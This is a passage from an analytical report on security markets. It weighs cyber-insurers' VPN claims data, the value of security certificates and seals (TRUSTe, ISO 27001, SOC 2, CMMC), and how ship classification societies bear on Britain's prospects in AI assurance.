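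Those figures are shares of claims, so a supplier with more users will have more claims even if its products are equally secure. Palo Alto, a market leader, looks about 18 times safer than SonicWall on those figures, but almost all of the difference disappears in At-Bay's October 2025 rankings, which adjust for the number of users. TechRadar's *Even the most complex and advanced business VPN tools could still leave* describes these rankings. Users of SonicWall's VPN were 5.8 times more likely to suffer a ransomware attack, apparently compared with companies that had a cloud-based VPN or none. The figure was 5.5 for Palo Alto and 5.3 for Fortinet. At-Bay named Cisco's and Citrix's VPNs as the riskiest.

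If both sets of figures covered the same period, they would imply that At-Bay has about 17 times as many customers using SonicWall as using Palo Alto. Its customers are mostly small and medium-sized companies, so SonicWall is probably much more common among them. But the October rankings came out before the end of a wave of attacks that hit SonicWall especially hard.

One criminal group, Akira, caused more than 40 per cent of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025, and 86 per cent of the group's victims had a SonicWall device. SonicWall linked the attacks to a flaw it had repaired in 2024 and to customers who kept their old passwords when they moved to newer devices. The claims therefore depend on how customers and criminals behave as well as on the quality of the product. The ranking could easily change if a group chose a different target the following year.

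A second insurer, Coalition, found a similar order in its 2025 claims. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* ranks VPN suppliers by how often attackers targeted them, with SonicWall first, followed by Fortinet, Cisco, Citrix and Palo Alto. The article mentions no adjustment for each supplier's number of users.

Coalition's figures also point to a problem with At-Bay's adjusted rankings. Among companies with revenue above $100 million, 5.72 per cent made a claim in a year, compared with 1.21 per cent of those below $25 million. A supplier that sells to larger companies would therefore look riskier per user even if its products were just as secure. TechRadar mentions an adjustment for how common each product is, but none for customer size. Adjusting for size would probably improve Cisco's and Palo Alto's results.

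At-Bay has mixed interests. It pays for its customers' ransomware losses, so it has reason to learn which products are dangerous. But it also sells round-the-clock monitoring, which it recommends in its reports as the best protection. At-Bay says that none of its monitoring customers made an Akira claim in 2025, but it doesn't say how many such customers it had or how they differed from its other customers.

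Its claims do suggest that buying a well-known product isn't enough. About 60 per cent of Akira's victims had leading security software of the kind CrowdStrike sells. The only victims that avoided having all their files locked also had someone watching for alerts day and night. That makes it even harder for a buyer to judge a product by other customers' outcomes, which depend so much on how they used it.

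Neither insurer's figures are evidence that the largest firewall companies lead because they are safer. At-Bay found little difference between two of them and the much smaller SonicWall, and ranked Cisco among the worst. Neither insurer tracked sales, so customers may have begun to leave the riskier suppliers without it appearing in these figures.

Replacing a SonicWall device with a Fortinet one would be a lot of trouble for a customer and, on At-Bay's figures, would reduce its risk only slightly. The customer might gain more by giving up VPN devices altogether, as At-Bay recommends. Companies with a VPN device on their own premises were 3.7 times more likely to suffer a ransomware attack than those with a cloud-based VPN or none. Some of that difference may come from companies that don't need remote access and therefore give attackers fewer ways in.

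Zscaler, whose cloud service checks whether each user may reach a particular resource, is one company that could benefit. CrowdStrike agreed in November 2026 to buy it for $43.9 billion. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*, reports that CrowdStrike plans to sell both companies' products under a single contract, partly to reach about 8,000 Zscaler customers that don't yet buy from it. If those customers add Falcon, CrowdStrike's market share will rise, but the convenience of a single contract could explain the increase just as well as a judgement about safety could.

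## Security certificates: voluntary seals and conditions of purchase

A buyer who can't judge a security product can ask whether an outside auditor has approved it or the company that makes it. The best-known certificates cover how a company works rather than what it sells, so a company can hold them and still ship a program with a serious flaw. ISO 27001, an international standard, requires a company to identify threats to its information, choose controls against them and keep reviewing both. In a SOC 2 report, which American software buyers often ask for, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, such as those over who can see customers' data.

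The seller usually chooses and pays the auditor, as medical device makers do with Europe's notified bodies. The buyer relies on the result but has no say in who does the audit or how thorough it is.

A voluntary seal helps a company only if buyers notice it, believe it and care about it. When a certificate is a condition of purchase, sellers need it to compete, even if buyers privately think it worthless. The same certificate can be both. ISO 27001 is a voluntary standard, for example, but a bank can make it a condition of purchase by refusing suppliers that don't have it.

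*The stock market impact of information security* (2019) describes certificates as badges that a company can display, and notes that other, possibly more effective, security investments lack this signalling value. A company that mainly wants a reputation for security may therefore pay for certification first.

### Edelman's study of website seals

In January 2006, Direct Revenue held a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of such seals for websites. The company made advertising software that was known to install itself without users' consent and that disguised itself as a printer driver to avoid removal. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) set out to measure how common such companies were among TRUSTe's members.

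Edelman needed to identify bad sites, which neither users nor issuers could easily do. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its software visited websites automatically, entered a different email address in each sign-up form, and counted the messages each address received. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman then matched the ratings of about half a million popular sites to the membership lists of TRUSTe and a competitor, BBBOnLine.

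| Issuer | Certified sites in the sample | Untrustworthy sites among them | Share of certified sites | Share of uncertified sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, TRUSTe had certified 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy sites and 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy ones. A user who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

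The result held after Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and type. It also held, more weakly, among only the sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But those tests didn't match TRUSTe's rules, which allowed a site to send its users hundreds of emails a week. Some of the 50 sites may therefore have followed TRUSTe's rules, which didn't cover what users cared about.

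TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's findings when an early version circulated, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Neither point rebuts the findings, because Edelman compared certified sites with sites that had no seal. An issuer can turn away the worst applicants and still certify a group that is worse than the sites that never applied.

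This can happen because dubious sites have more to gain from a seal. Suppose a seal costs $8,000 a year. It would bring $5,000 of extra profit to a well-known shop that customers already trust, and $50,000 to an obscure site that sells email addresses. If both would pass the check, only the obscure site applies. A strict check would reverse this, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. It earned up to $7,999 a year from each site it certified and no certification fee from a site it refused. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

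Users should eventually learn to ignore such a seal, and sites should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that some users learn slowly, so a seal's reputable early members lend credibility to the worse ones that join later. The history fits. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 per cent of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006. (He judged the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate.)

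BBBOnLine checked applicants more carefully and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Edelman sees some positive value in its seal, but three bad sites are too few to be sure. Among sites with downloads or forms, his estimate for BBBOnLine is in the opposite direction, and neither difference is statistically significant.

The stricter issuer, BBBOnLine, also did worse commercially. Its checks created a backlog, and it had issued only 631 privacy certificates, while its other seal, which involved less scrutiny, had some 50,000 members. It later closed the privacy programme to new applicants. Certifiers compete for customers, and many companies prefer an easy test.

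### Do certified companies do better?

Even a weak seal can bring in money. Edelman cites research by Baye and Morgan, who found that merchants on price-comparison sites could charge more without losing customers if they had a seal. Hundreds of companies also renewed their TRUSTe seals every year, and any of them could have measured the benefit by showing the seal to randomly chosen visitors.

Investors seem to value ISO 27001 as well. Across 111 announcements by companies that had earned the certificate, share prices rose significantly more than market movements would predict. Other research links the certificate to higher profits, sales and output per worker. However, share prices reflect investors' expectations, and investors may be inferring something else from the announcement, such as a plan to pursue larger customers.

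Companies also choose whether to apply. A well-run company with money to spare finds the audit easier, and it would probably have grown faster than its competitors anyway. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing each certified company with an uncertified one of similar size and past performance. Companies that earned ISO 9000, an older certificate for quality management, did better than every comparison group after three years, but the size and timing of the improvement depended on the group used. Matching on past performance also doesn't account for companies that seek a certificate because a big customer has already promised them a contract.

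The samples are also rather select. In a doctoral thesis on ISO 27001, Podrecca studied 143 companies listed on American stock markets. A listed company already publishes audited accounts and often has a familiar name, so customers may learn less from its certificate than from a small supplier's. A certificate also does less to distinguish a company when many of its competitors have one. In *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC*, Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen (2026) found that 35 of 97 Finnish information technology companies were certified.

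A certificate might instead protect a company after something goes wrong. In an online experiment with 202 people, *The Effects of ISO 27001 Certificate and CSR Performance on Investors’ Responses* found that participants reacted less harshly to a data breach if the company had a certificate from an independent body. The certificate seemed to protect the company less if the certifier was connected to the company's financial auditor. People apparently discount a certificate when they learn of a conflict of interest, but the experimenters told participants about the connection, and ordinary customers would have to find out for themselves.

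Security labels on cameras, doorbells and other connected devices are aimed at ordinary shoppers. Singapore's label has four levels instead of a single pass mark. In surveys and hypothetical choices, people generally prefer labelled devices and say they would pay more for them. Such answers probably overstate what people would pay in a shop, because the researcher draws attention to the label and the participant spends no money. Much of the harm from a hijacked camera also falls on strangers, which gives buyers less reason to pay for security. A retailer could find out what the label is worth by showing it to a random half of its online customers, as Edelman suggested for website seals.

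### The allegations against Delve

Getting a SOC 2 report usually takes months of collecting evidence. Delve, an American start-up, promised to cut this to days with AI and quickly reached a valuation of $300 million.

In March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) accused the company in *Delve* of producing fake evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for them. The writer also alleged that Delve skipped major requirements while telling clients they had fully complied, and that its "US-based auditors" were Indian firms that approved reports without proper checks. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), describes the writer as a former Delve client.

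Delve denied this. According to The American Bazaar, it said that it only organises information for auditors, that independent and accredited firms issue the reports, and that clients may choose their own auditor. It described the supposedly fake evidence as templates. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve has since left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. (Captain Compliance sells compliance services itself.)

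These are still allegations, but Delve's defence doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A start-up often wants a SOC 2 report because a large customer won't sign a contract without one. The start-up benefits from a fast, cheap report, and gains nothing more from a thorough one if the customer can't tell the difference. If the allegations are true, customers treated companies with made-up controls the same as companies that had paid for real ones.

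### Federal cloud services and the Cyber Resilience Act

Governments can make a certificate matter by refusing to buy without one, as the US government plans to do with DNA bought with federal grants. FedRAMP, which began in 2011, sets the security checks for cloud services that US federal agencies use. The seller normally pays an independent assessor to test its service against a long list of controls, and preparing for the assessment can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

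For most of FedRAMP's history, a seller also needed an agency to sponsor its application. A new company had to persuade one federal customer to wait through the review before it could sell to the others. This favoured companies that already had government contacts and enough money for a long review, whether or not their services were safer. In 2025 the government began testing a faster process, FedRAMP 20x, which drops the sponsor requirement and relies more on automated checks. If finding a sponsor was the main obstacle, small companies should gain federal sales under the new process, even though they must still prove that they are secure.

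The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, including those sold to private buyers. Manufacturers must fix security flaws for as long as they support a product, and a product that doesn't comply can't legally carry the CE mark or go on sale. Makers of most products may assess compliance themselves, but firewalls and some other sensitive products need an outside assessment.

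Much of the cost comes from documentation, testing and years of updates, which will burden small manufacturers most. The Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws from September 2026 and to meet its main requirements from December 2027. Any effect on market share should therefore appear mostly after 2027. The Act may remove the cheapest insecure devices from sale, but it sets a minimum standard, so it will do little for manufacturers that far exceed that standard.

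### Certification for defence suppliers

The Pentagon came close to imposing a much tougher condition on its suppliers. Since 2017, companies that handle its sensitive but unclassified information have had to follow a list of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. For eight years the Pentagon largely accepted their own assurances that they complied. When its inspector general reviewed 10 research contractors in 2022, all 10 were breaking the rules, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

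The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to enforce the existing controls. From 10 November 2025, contractors had to assess themselves to win certain contracts. A year later, many of those handling sensitive information would have needed an outside assessor to examine their records, interview staff and test selected controls. A certificate generally lasts three years, and without one a company couldn't have competed for the contracts covered, however good or cheap its product.

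Estimates of the cost vary because they cover different things. The Pentagon put a small company's first outside assessment at about $102,000, including about $31,000 for the assessor. It left out the cost of the controls because the law already required them. The Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026), which represents small companies within the government, estimated that the total could reach $593,800, or $388,600 for a company allowed to assess itself.

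The SBA's figures suggest that a company that assesses itself honestly would still pay about two-thirds as much as one that uses an outside assessor, so outside assessment isn't the main expense. A company that claims to have controls it never installed saves much more, and the inspector general's review suggests that such companies are not rare.

The burden would still have fallen hardest on small companies. Using the SBA's higher figure, a supplier with sales of $2 million a year would spend about 10 per cent of them on compliance if it spread the cost over the three years. A company with a hundred times the sales would spend about 1 per cent, even if its bill were ten times as large. CSIS adds that a newcomer may have to pay for all of this before it can bid for its first defence contract, while established contractors with compliant networks can already bid. Contractors on cost-reimbursement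 contracts may recover some of the money from the government, but those on fixed-price contracts have to include it in their bids.

Large contractors applied the condition more widely than the Pentagon had intended. The Pentagon expected most small companies to need only the lowest of three levels, which covers basic security. But large contractors increasingly demanded the second level from subcontractors who had no access to sensitive information, in case they received some later. This demand costs a large contractor little because the subcontractor pays to meet it.

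There were also too few assessors. The system had 92 approved assessment organisations in late 2025, and the SBA counted more than 120,000 small companies that would have had to comply. Not all of them needed an outside assessment, but if half did, each organisation would have had to complete about 220 a year, not counting larger companies. A careful company could therefore lose a contract because no assessor was available to inspect it.

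On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments before the main deadline. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the suspension to prohibitive costs that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Contractors must still follow the controls and assess themselves, with some government inspections. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department then received more than 1,100 responses from contractors, over half of which supported the pause. The Pentagon's chief information officer also criticised CMMC for judging security at a single point in time, which is a fair objection because the certificate lasts three years.

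The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, replied that the industry had already tried self-assessment and that it had failed. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the inspector general's findings support its claim. The suspension also penalised contractors that had paid early for an outside assessment, because they now compete with companies that only have to assess themselves.

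Many contractors seem to want the certificate anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a Redspin survey either had second-level certification or were still working towards it. Redspin sells these assessments, so its respondents may be unusually committed to certification. Still, if the main contractors keep asking for certificates, subcontractors will need them to win work whatever the Pentagon requires.

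Some Pentagon offices had begun requiring second-level assessments in 2026, before the suspension removed the requirement from open tenders. Researchers could compare who bid for and won those contracts with who bid for and won similar contracts without the requirement. If the requirement mainly favoured secure companies, certified suppliers of every size should have won more often. Small suppliers, even those with good security, should have stopped bidding if it mainly favoured large companies.

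By late October the Pentagon's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes to the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

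## Ship classification and AI assurance: countries that test and countries that build

The *testing industry* consists of companies that inspect, test and certify products made by other companies, which form the *tested industry*. Just as an assessor who certifies defence contractors earns a fee whether or not they win contracts, a country can lead in one industry and have almost none of the other. British policy depends on this, because the government wants Britain to lead in testing AI although most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese.

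Respected testers might help local manufacturers, because buyers trust goods from a country known for careful testing or because manufacturers learn from the testers. Successful manufacturers might instead create work for local testers, who know the factories. Or testing and manufacturing might end up in different countries, because a buyer can hire a tester from any country. Careful testing wins sales for a country's manufacturers only in the first case.

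Shipbuilding is a good case for examining these possibilities because organizations have tested ships since the eighteenth century, and several countries have gained or lost a large shipbuilding industry since then.

### What a classification society does

Insurers and cargo owners can't easily tell how well a yard has built a ship, so they rely on *classification societies*. A society publishes technical rules for hulls, machinery and equipment. It checks the plans of a new ship against those rules, sends surveyors to the yard during construction, and inspects the ship periodically once it is in service. A ship that passes is "in class", and the society can withdraw its class for defects or missed surveys. Insurers usually require ships to be in class, and many governments let the societies carry out safety inspections that international law requires. The owner generally chooses the society,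 and like Europe's notified bodies, the society depends on fees from the industry it inspects.

The oldest society, Lloyd's Register, grew out of a London coffee house where marine insurers met. In the early twentieth century it graded most iron and steel ships from 100A1 down to 75A1, as Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Early 20th century Register Books* explains. The final 1 meant that the anchors, chains and ropes were satisfactory. By the middle of the century 100A1 had become the standard grade, and the society dropped 90A1 in the 1950s, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Mid-20th century Register Books*. The scale had become almost a pass mark, so a shipyard got little credit for exceeding it.

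### British yards and Lloyd's Register

The table compares Britain's share of new ships with the position of Lloyd's Register. Most of the shipbuilding figures for years before 1940 come from *Towards a Theory of British Economic Decline* (Lorenz, 1990), and most of the later ones from Potter's *How the UK Lost Its Shipbuilding Industry*. The figures for Lloyd's Register come from its own histories and from Lloyd's List's *Top 10 classification societies 2025* (2025).

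| Period | Britain's share of ships built | Position of Lloyd's Register |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1880s | – | Almost half of world shipping |
| 1892–99 | 75% | – |
| 1900–14 | About 60% | Nearly half of the world fleet (1914) |
| 1920–29 | 45% | – |
| 1930–39 | 35% | – |
| 1947 | 57% | – |
| 1957 | 17% | – |
| Late 1960s | About 5% | – |
| 1990s | Under 1% | – |
| 2020s | No commercial ships in 2023 | Fourth-largest society (2025) |

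As the fourth-largest society, Lloyd's Register can have at most a quarter of the fleet, so its share has fallen by roughly half or more since 1914, while British yards have lost practically all of their share of new ships. A society's share of the fleet changes more slowly than a country's share of new ships, because ships can stay in service for 25 years or longer. But British shipbuilding collapsed more than 50 years ago, so this lag can't explain the difference.

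Britain led in both ship classification and shipbuilding before 1914, but careful testing probably did not help its yards. Lloyd's Register was already about 90 years old in the middle of the nineteenth century, when American yards could build wooden ships for 20 to 25 per cent less than British yards and threatened to put them out of business.

British yards recovered when iron and steam replaced wood and sail. Potter attributes the recovery to cheap coal, cheap iron and skilled workers who earned less than Americans. In 1900 British yards built 15.2 tons of shipping per worker, compared with 11.6 in the United States and 6.3 in Germany, according to Lorenz.

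British shipbuilders probably did create some work for surveyors, who had most of the world's new ships close to home. But both industries also had the same customers. British shipowners bought most of the ships that British yards built, and London's insurers needed someone to check those ships. Britain's large merchant fleet may therefore have supported both its shipbuilders and its surveyors.

The decline after 1945 is stronger evidence, because Lloyd's Register kept its reputation while British yards lost their customers. By the early 1960s, a British yard needed 187 hours of work per ton of steel, adjusted for ship type, while a Japanese yard needed 70. A government-commissioned report on why British shipowners were ordering abroad gave the main reasons as price, delivery dates, credit, and British builders' reluctance to install foreign engines, and safety was not among them.

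Foreign yards supplied 3 per cent of new tonnage for the British fleet in 1951–55 and 74 per cent in 1966–70. An owner who switched from a Scottish yard to a Japanese one could keep the same classification society, so the society didn't have to lose business when the yard did. Lloyd's Register Foundation describes how attention shifted towards East Asia as British shipbuilding declined. Lloyd's Register was well prepared for this because it had appointed surveyors in Shanghai and Hong Kong in the nineteenth century.

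Caution about safety may even have done British yards some harm. American yards had built ships very quickly during the war by welding together prefabricated sections, but several welded ships cracked in two. British builders and shipowners remained suspicious of welding. As late as 1954 the builders noted that "owners do not want a welded box, they expect plenty of riveting". Potter gives more weight to the cost of new equipment, cramped sites and distrust between unions and managers, so safety was probably a minor reason for the delay in adopting the American methods. Japanese yards adopted and improved them.

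### Japan, Korea and China

Japan became the world's largest shipbuilder in 1956. It launched 1.75 million gross tons that year and Britain launched 1.38 million, according to *Japan's Shipbuilding*, a newspaper notice from 1957. (Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume.) The figures came from Lloyd's Register, the British ship classification society.

South Korea followed, starting from almost nothing in the 1970s and reaching nearly 40 per cent of world production in the early 2000s (Tan 2017, *Race in the Shipbuilding Industry*). China has since overtaken both countries. The next table combines the Lloyd's List ranking with figures from the Japan Ship Exporters' Association's *Current Status of Japan Shipbuilding Industry*.

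| Society | Home country | Rank by gross tonnage, 2025 | Home country's share of ships completed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | United States | 1 | 3% at most |
| DNV | Norway | 2 | Under 3% |
| ClassNK | Japan | 3 | 14.0% |
| Lloyd's Register | Britain | 4 | Under 3% |
| China Classification Society | China | 5 | 52.6% |
| Bureau Veritas | France | 6 | Under 3% |
| Korean Register | South Korea | 7 | 27.6% |

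(The figures for Western countries are upper limits. All European countries together built 2.8 per cent of the tonnage, and the group that includes the United States built 3.0 per cent.)

China, South Korea and Japan built 94 per cent of the world's new tonnage in 2025, but their classification societies rank fifth, seventh and third. The largest comes from a country that builds almost no merchant ships. China's biggest state-owned shipbuilder produced more commercial tonnage in 2024 than the entire American industry has since the Second World War, according to CSIS's *China Dominates the Shipbuilding Industry*.

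The ranking varies slightly by measure. iMarine's *2025 Top 10 Classification Societies Revealed* puts ClassNK first by number of ships and second by the weight its ships can carry. Lloyd's Register is fourth or fifth on every measure, and the Korean Register is seventh or eighth.

Shipbuilders do seem to have created some demand for local classification societies. In the early twentieth century, Lloyd's Register had a code letter for each rival society, none of them Japanese. The 1958/59 edition of its register, published soon after Japan became the largest builder, included a code for the society now known as ClassNK. By 2015 ClassNK had about 21 per cent of the world's classed fleet and more than 25 per cent of the tonnage built the previous year, according to its own figures in Maritime Professional's *ClassNK is World's Largest Classification Society* (2015). The Chinese society rose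 from sixth place to fifth in 2025. In an older example from Britain, shipbuilders and shipowners on the Clyde founded the British Corporation to compete with Lloyd's Register. The two societies merged in 1949.

But this effect is much too weak to give the countries that build the most ships the largest classification societies. South Korea has been one of the top two shipbuilding countries for decades, and its society is still seventh. This is probably because shipowners, rather than yards, choose the society. More than two-thirds of the tonnage that Chinese yards delivered in 2025 went to foreign owners (OECD, 2026). A Greek owner who has used an American society for 20 years has little reason to switch because the next ship is built in Shanghai.

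The Asian societies may simply need more time, since the world fleet includes many ships ordered before China's rise, but this seems to be only part of the explanation, because Western societies are also winning many recent orders. ABS reports that it has the leading share of ships on order in China, South Korea and Japan, and DNV (2026) puts its own share of the world market for new ships at 26 per cent. Both figures are self-reported.

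Britain's own fleet doesn't explain the position of Lloyd's Register either. Ships on the British register made up only 0.4 per cent of the world trading fleet by carrying capacity at the end of 2025, according to the Department for Transport in DfT's *Shipping fleet statistics*. (British companies own other ships that sail under foreign flags, so this understates the local demand somewhat.)

### Did the testers help any of the yards?

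If a respected classification society gave its home country's shipyards an advantage, American, Norwegian and British yards should have kept more of the market than they did. The European Union's share of deliveries fell from over 20 per cent in 2000 to 4–5 per cent recently, although several of the largest societies remained European throughout. The OECD's measure adjusts tonnage for the amount of work each type of ship needs, which raises the share of European yards because they build complicated ships.

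The OECD mainly attributes China's success to low wages and government support. Its researchers compared 1,777 orders from 2020 to 2024 and found that Chinese yards charged nearly 10 per cent less than yards in other major shipbuilding countries for medium-sized container ships and about 14 per cent less for the largest refined-oil tankers. A buyer can have the same Western classification society certify a ship from either a Chinese yard or a more expensive one, so the certificate gives the more expensive yard no advantage.

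Strict safety requirements may still help yards that build difficult ships. The OECD reports that many yards in its member countries have moved into cruise ships, gas carriers and offshore platforms, where advanced technology, customisation and safety matter more and price matters less. Cruise ships have made up about 65 per cent of the EU's output over the past decade. For ships that carry liquefied natural gas, the Chinese discount is only about 5 per cent. This is the best sign in shipbuilding that buyers pay for a yard's ability to meet high standards, but the data don't separate safety from technical skill. Even so, Chinese yards now build gas carriers and have begun to build large cruise ships.

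The testers also earn much less than the yards, so a country that loses its yards but keeps its testers is left with a respectable but far smaller business. Lloyd's Register had sales of £667.7 million in the year to June 2025, with £540.3 million from its main maritime business and the rest from software and training, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2025* (2025). The OECD estimates that Chinese shipbuilders received $1.3 billion in subsidies in 2024, about 2.5 per cent of their revenue, which implies revenue of around $52 billion. The maritime sales of Lloyd's Register are little more than 1 per cent of that.

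Much of the employment moves too, because surveyors have to work where the ships are. The owner of the testing company keeps the profit. In this case the owner is a British charity that funds safety research, and the company gave it £5 million in the year to June 2025.

### Companies that inspect other goods

Ordinary goods are also often inspected by companies based outside the countries that make them. Three of the largest inspection companies are SGS of Geneva, Bureau Veritas of Paris and Intertek of London. They test toys, clothes, electronics and food, much of it from factories in Asia, and run laboratories near those factories. Switzerland has not become a leading toy manufacturer as a result of SGS's success in testing.

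This is partly because a European shop that imports kettles wants a report from a company it knows, and can refuse a shipment that arrives without one. The Chinese factory may pay for the test, but it needs a tester the shop will accept. That gives testers from importing countries an early advantage, even if laboratories in the exporting country can later do the same work for less.

### Exporting rules without owning the testers

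A market's size can also give its regulators influence over other countries' products. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term *Brussels effect* for the way companies follow EU rules in countries that never adopted them. Her 2020 book of that name gives five conditions for it. The market has to be too valuable to abandon. Its authorities have to be able to write and enforce detailed rules, and they have to prefer strict rules to lenient ones. The rules have to apply to something that can't easily move, such as sales to local consumers, rather than to something like an investment fund, which could relocate. Finally, making one version for the whole world has to be cheaper or easier than making several.

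Suppose a software company earns $20 million a year in profit in a large market and $3 million in a small one. Meeting a strict new rule would cost $4 million a year if the company changed its product everywhere, and $6 million if it maintained a separate version. If the large market adopts the rule, the company changes its product everywhere. If only the small market adopts it, the company leaves that market. The rule is the same and equally good for safety in both cases.

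The large market in this example has exported its rule, but it may have no testers of its own. An American laboratory could do all the testing, or the law could let the company check itself, as the EU's AI Act does for many high-risk systems. The opposite is true of Lloyd's Register, which sells its services worldwide from a country with a tiny share of the world's fleet and almost no shipyards.

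Lawmakers in a large market can also decide whose tests are accepted there. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) point out in *Assuring growth* that Article 39 of the EU's AI Act could allow British organisations to assess high-risk AI systems for the EU market. This would require an agreement between Britain and the EU, and the organisations would have to meet the EU's criteria. A skilled British tester could therefore lose European work for purely legal reasons.

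EU rules already seem to influence British customers. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), cites a study by a group of British regulators. The study found that buyers of AI testing were increasingly looking to the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits when choosing what to buy. British testers can profit from foreign rules but have little control over what those rules require.

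### The $276 billion forecast

*AI assurance* means measuring and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. It includes technical tests, audits, and advice on managing risk. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued in July 2024 that Britain could take a very large share of the AI assurance market. They cited a forecast by the investment firm Juniper Ventures that worldwide sales of "AI assurance technology" would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030.

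That would require sales to more than double every year for seven years. The forecast also covers far more than testing. It includes auditing and risk-management tools, techniques for making AI systems pursue their developers' goals, security for the computers that run them, and ways of identifying AI-generated content. Developers may do much of this work themselves. When an AI company improves the training of its own model, that work brings no revenue to outside testers, just as better welding at a shipyard brings none to Lloyd's Register. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways acknowledge that many of the technologies don't exist yet or are in their infancy.

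To estimate Britain's part, they assume it would match its 2022 share of the world cybersecurity market, about 8.5 per cent. This gives almost $24 billion, or £18 billion, a year by 2030. They present the figure as an illustration and say that Britain could do considerably better.

The 8.5 per cent share is a reasonable starting point, because the two industries need similar skills and have many of the same customers. But nearly every organisation buys cybersecurity, whereas only a few companies develop the most powerful AI models. If those companies buy much of the world's assurance and prefer suppliers near their offices, Britain's share could be much smaller. A country's share of one industry can also be a very poor guide to its share of another, as the figures for British shipbuilding and ship classification show.

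They cite Deloitte's purchase of Gryphon Scientific, which tested AI models for biological and other risks, as part of the proof that British companies can establish themselves in the field. This example is also weaker than it looks, because Gryphon was American.

### The official estimate

DSIT used a different method in November 2024. Its consultants counted 524 companies in Britain that supplied AI assurance and estimated that these companies employed 12,572 people and contributed £1.01 billion to the economy. The £1.01 billion is *gross value added*, which is roughly a company's sales minus what it pays other businesses for goods and services.

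Only 84 of the 524 companies specialised in assurance. The others were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified businesses and 33 companies that mainly used AI themselves. Most of the specialists were small, and together they contributed £360 million, an average of just over £4 million each. A government study found only 17 such specialists in 2023. Part of the increase might come from better counting, but DSIT treats it as a sign of rapid growth.

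The official and private estimates clearly measure different things. DSIT's estimate of Britain's contribution, £1.01 billion, is about $1.3 billion, or four-fifths of Juniper Ventures' $1.6 billion estimate of worldwide sales in 2023. Britain can't plausibly have had most of the world market a year later. DSIT's figure probably includes a lot of consultancy and training that Juniper's leaves out, so we can learn little about one estimate by applying a percentage to the other.

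DSIT's forecast that the British market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 implies growth of about 18 or 19 per cent a year, while Juniper's forecast implies more than 100 per cent. The minister's foreword says the market could pass £6.53 billion "if action is taken", but the analysis behind that figure assumes that the growth of the previous five years will continue even if many of the existing obstacles remain, so the figure is a poor estimate of what government policy would add.

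DSIT also found that Britain's assurance market was larger relative to its economy than those of the United States, Germany and France. This is encouraging, but the measure is broad, and a country with a large consulting industry might do well on it without being especially good at testing AI.

### From a roadmap to paying customers

The market's main weakness in 2024 was that few customers had to buy assurance. DSIT found that most buyers wanted to protect their reputations and that many didn't understand what assurance could do for them. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 35 per cent were familiar with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. Britain had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance. Members of the public wanted simple signs of trust, such as a familiar brand or a certification mark, so a good scheme might have appealed to them.

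Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wanted the government to plan mandatory standards within three years, and spend £10 million on early research and £50 million on prizes and similar rewards. The government promised a website with guidance, a common vocabulary and a roadmap for independent assurance. It also said it intended to put binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

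The roadmap, published in September 2025, concentrated on making assurance a recognised profession, with a group of experts to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework. It also announced an £11 million innovation fund. These measures could make testers better and easier to trust, which would matter if buyers are avoiding them because they can't tell good ones from bad, but the measures didn't oblige anyone to buy a test. Demand for ship classification was stronger because owners without a certificate had trouble getting insurance.

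### Who might hire a British tester

British testers have a fairly secure market in organisations that use AI, wherever the models come from. A London bank that uses an American model to assess loan applications needs to know how the model performs on the bank's own customers and under British law. A local tester is well placed to find out. DSIT found that financial services, life sciences and drug companies were important customers of the specialists. These customers resemble shipowners more than shipyards, because they buy a product from abroad and want it checked before they rely on it.

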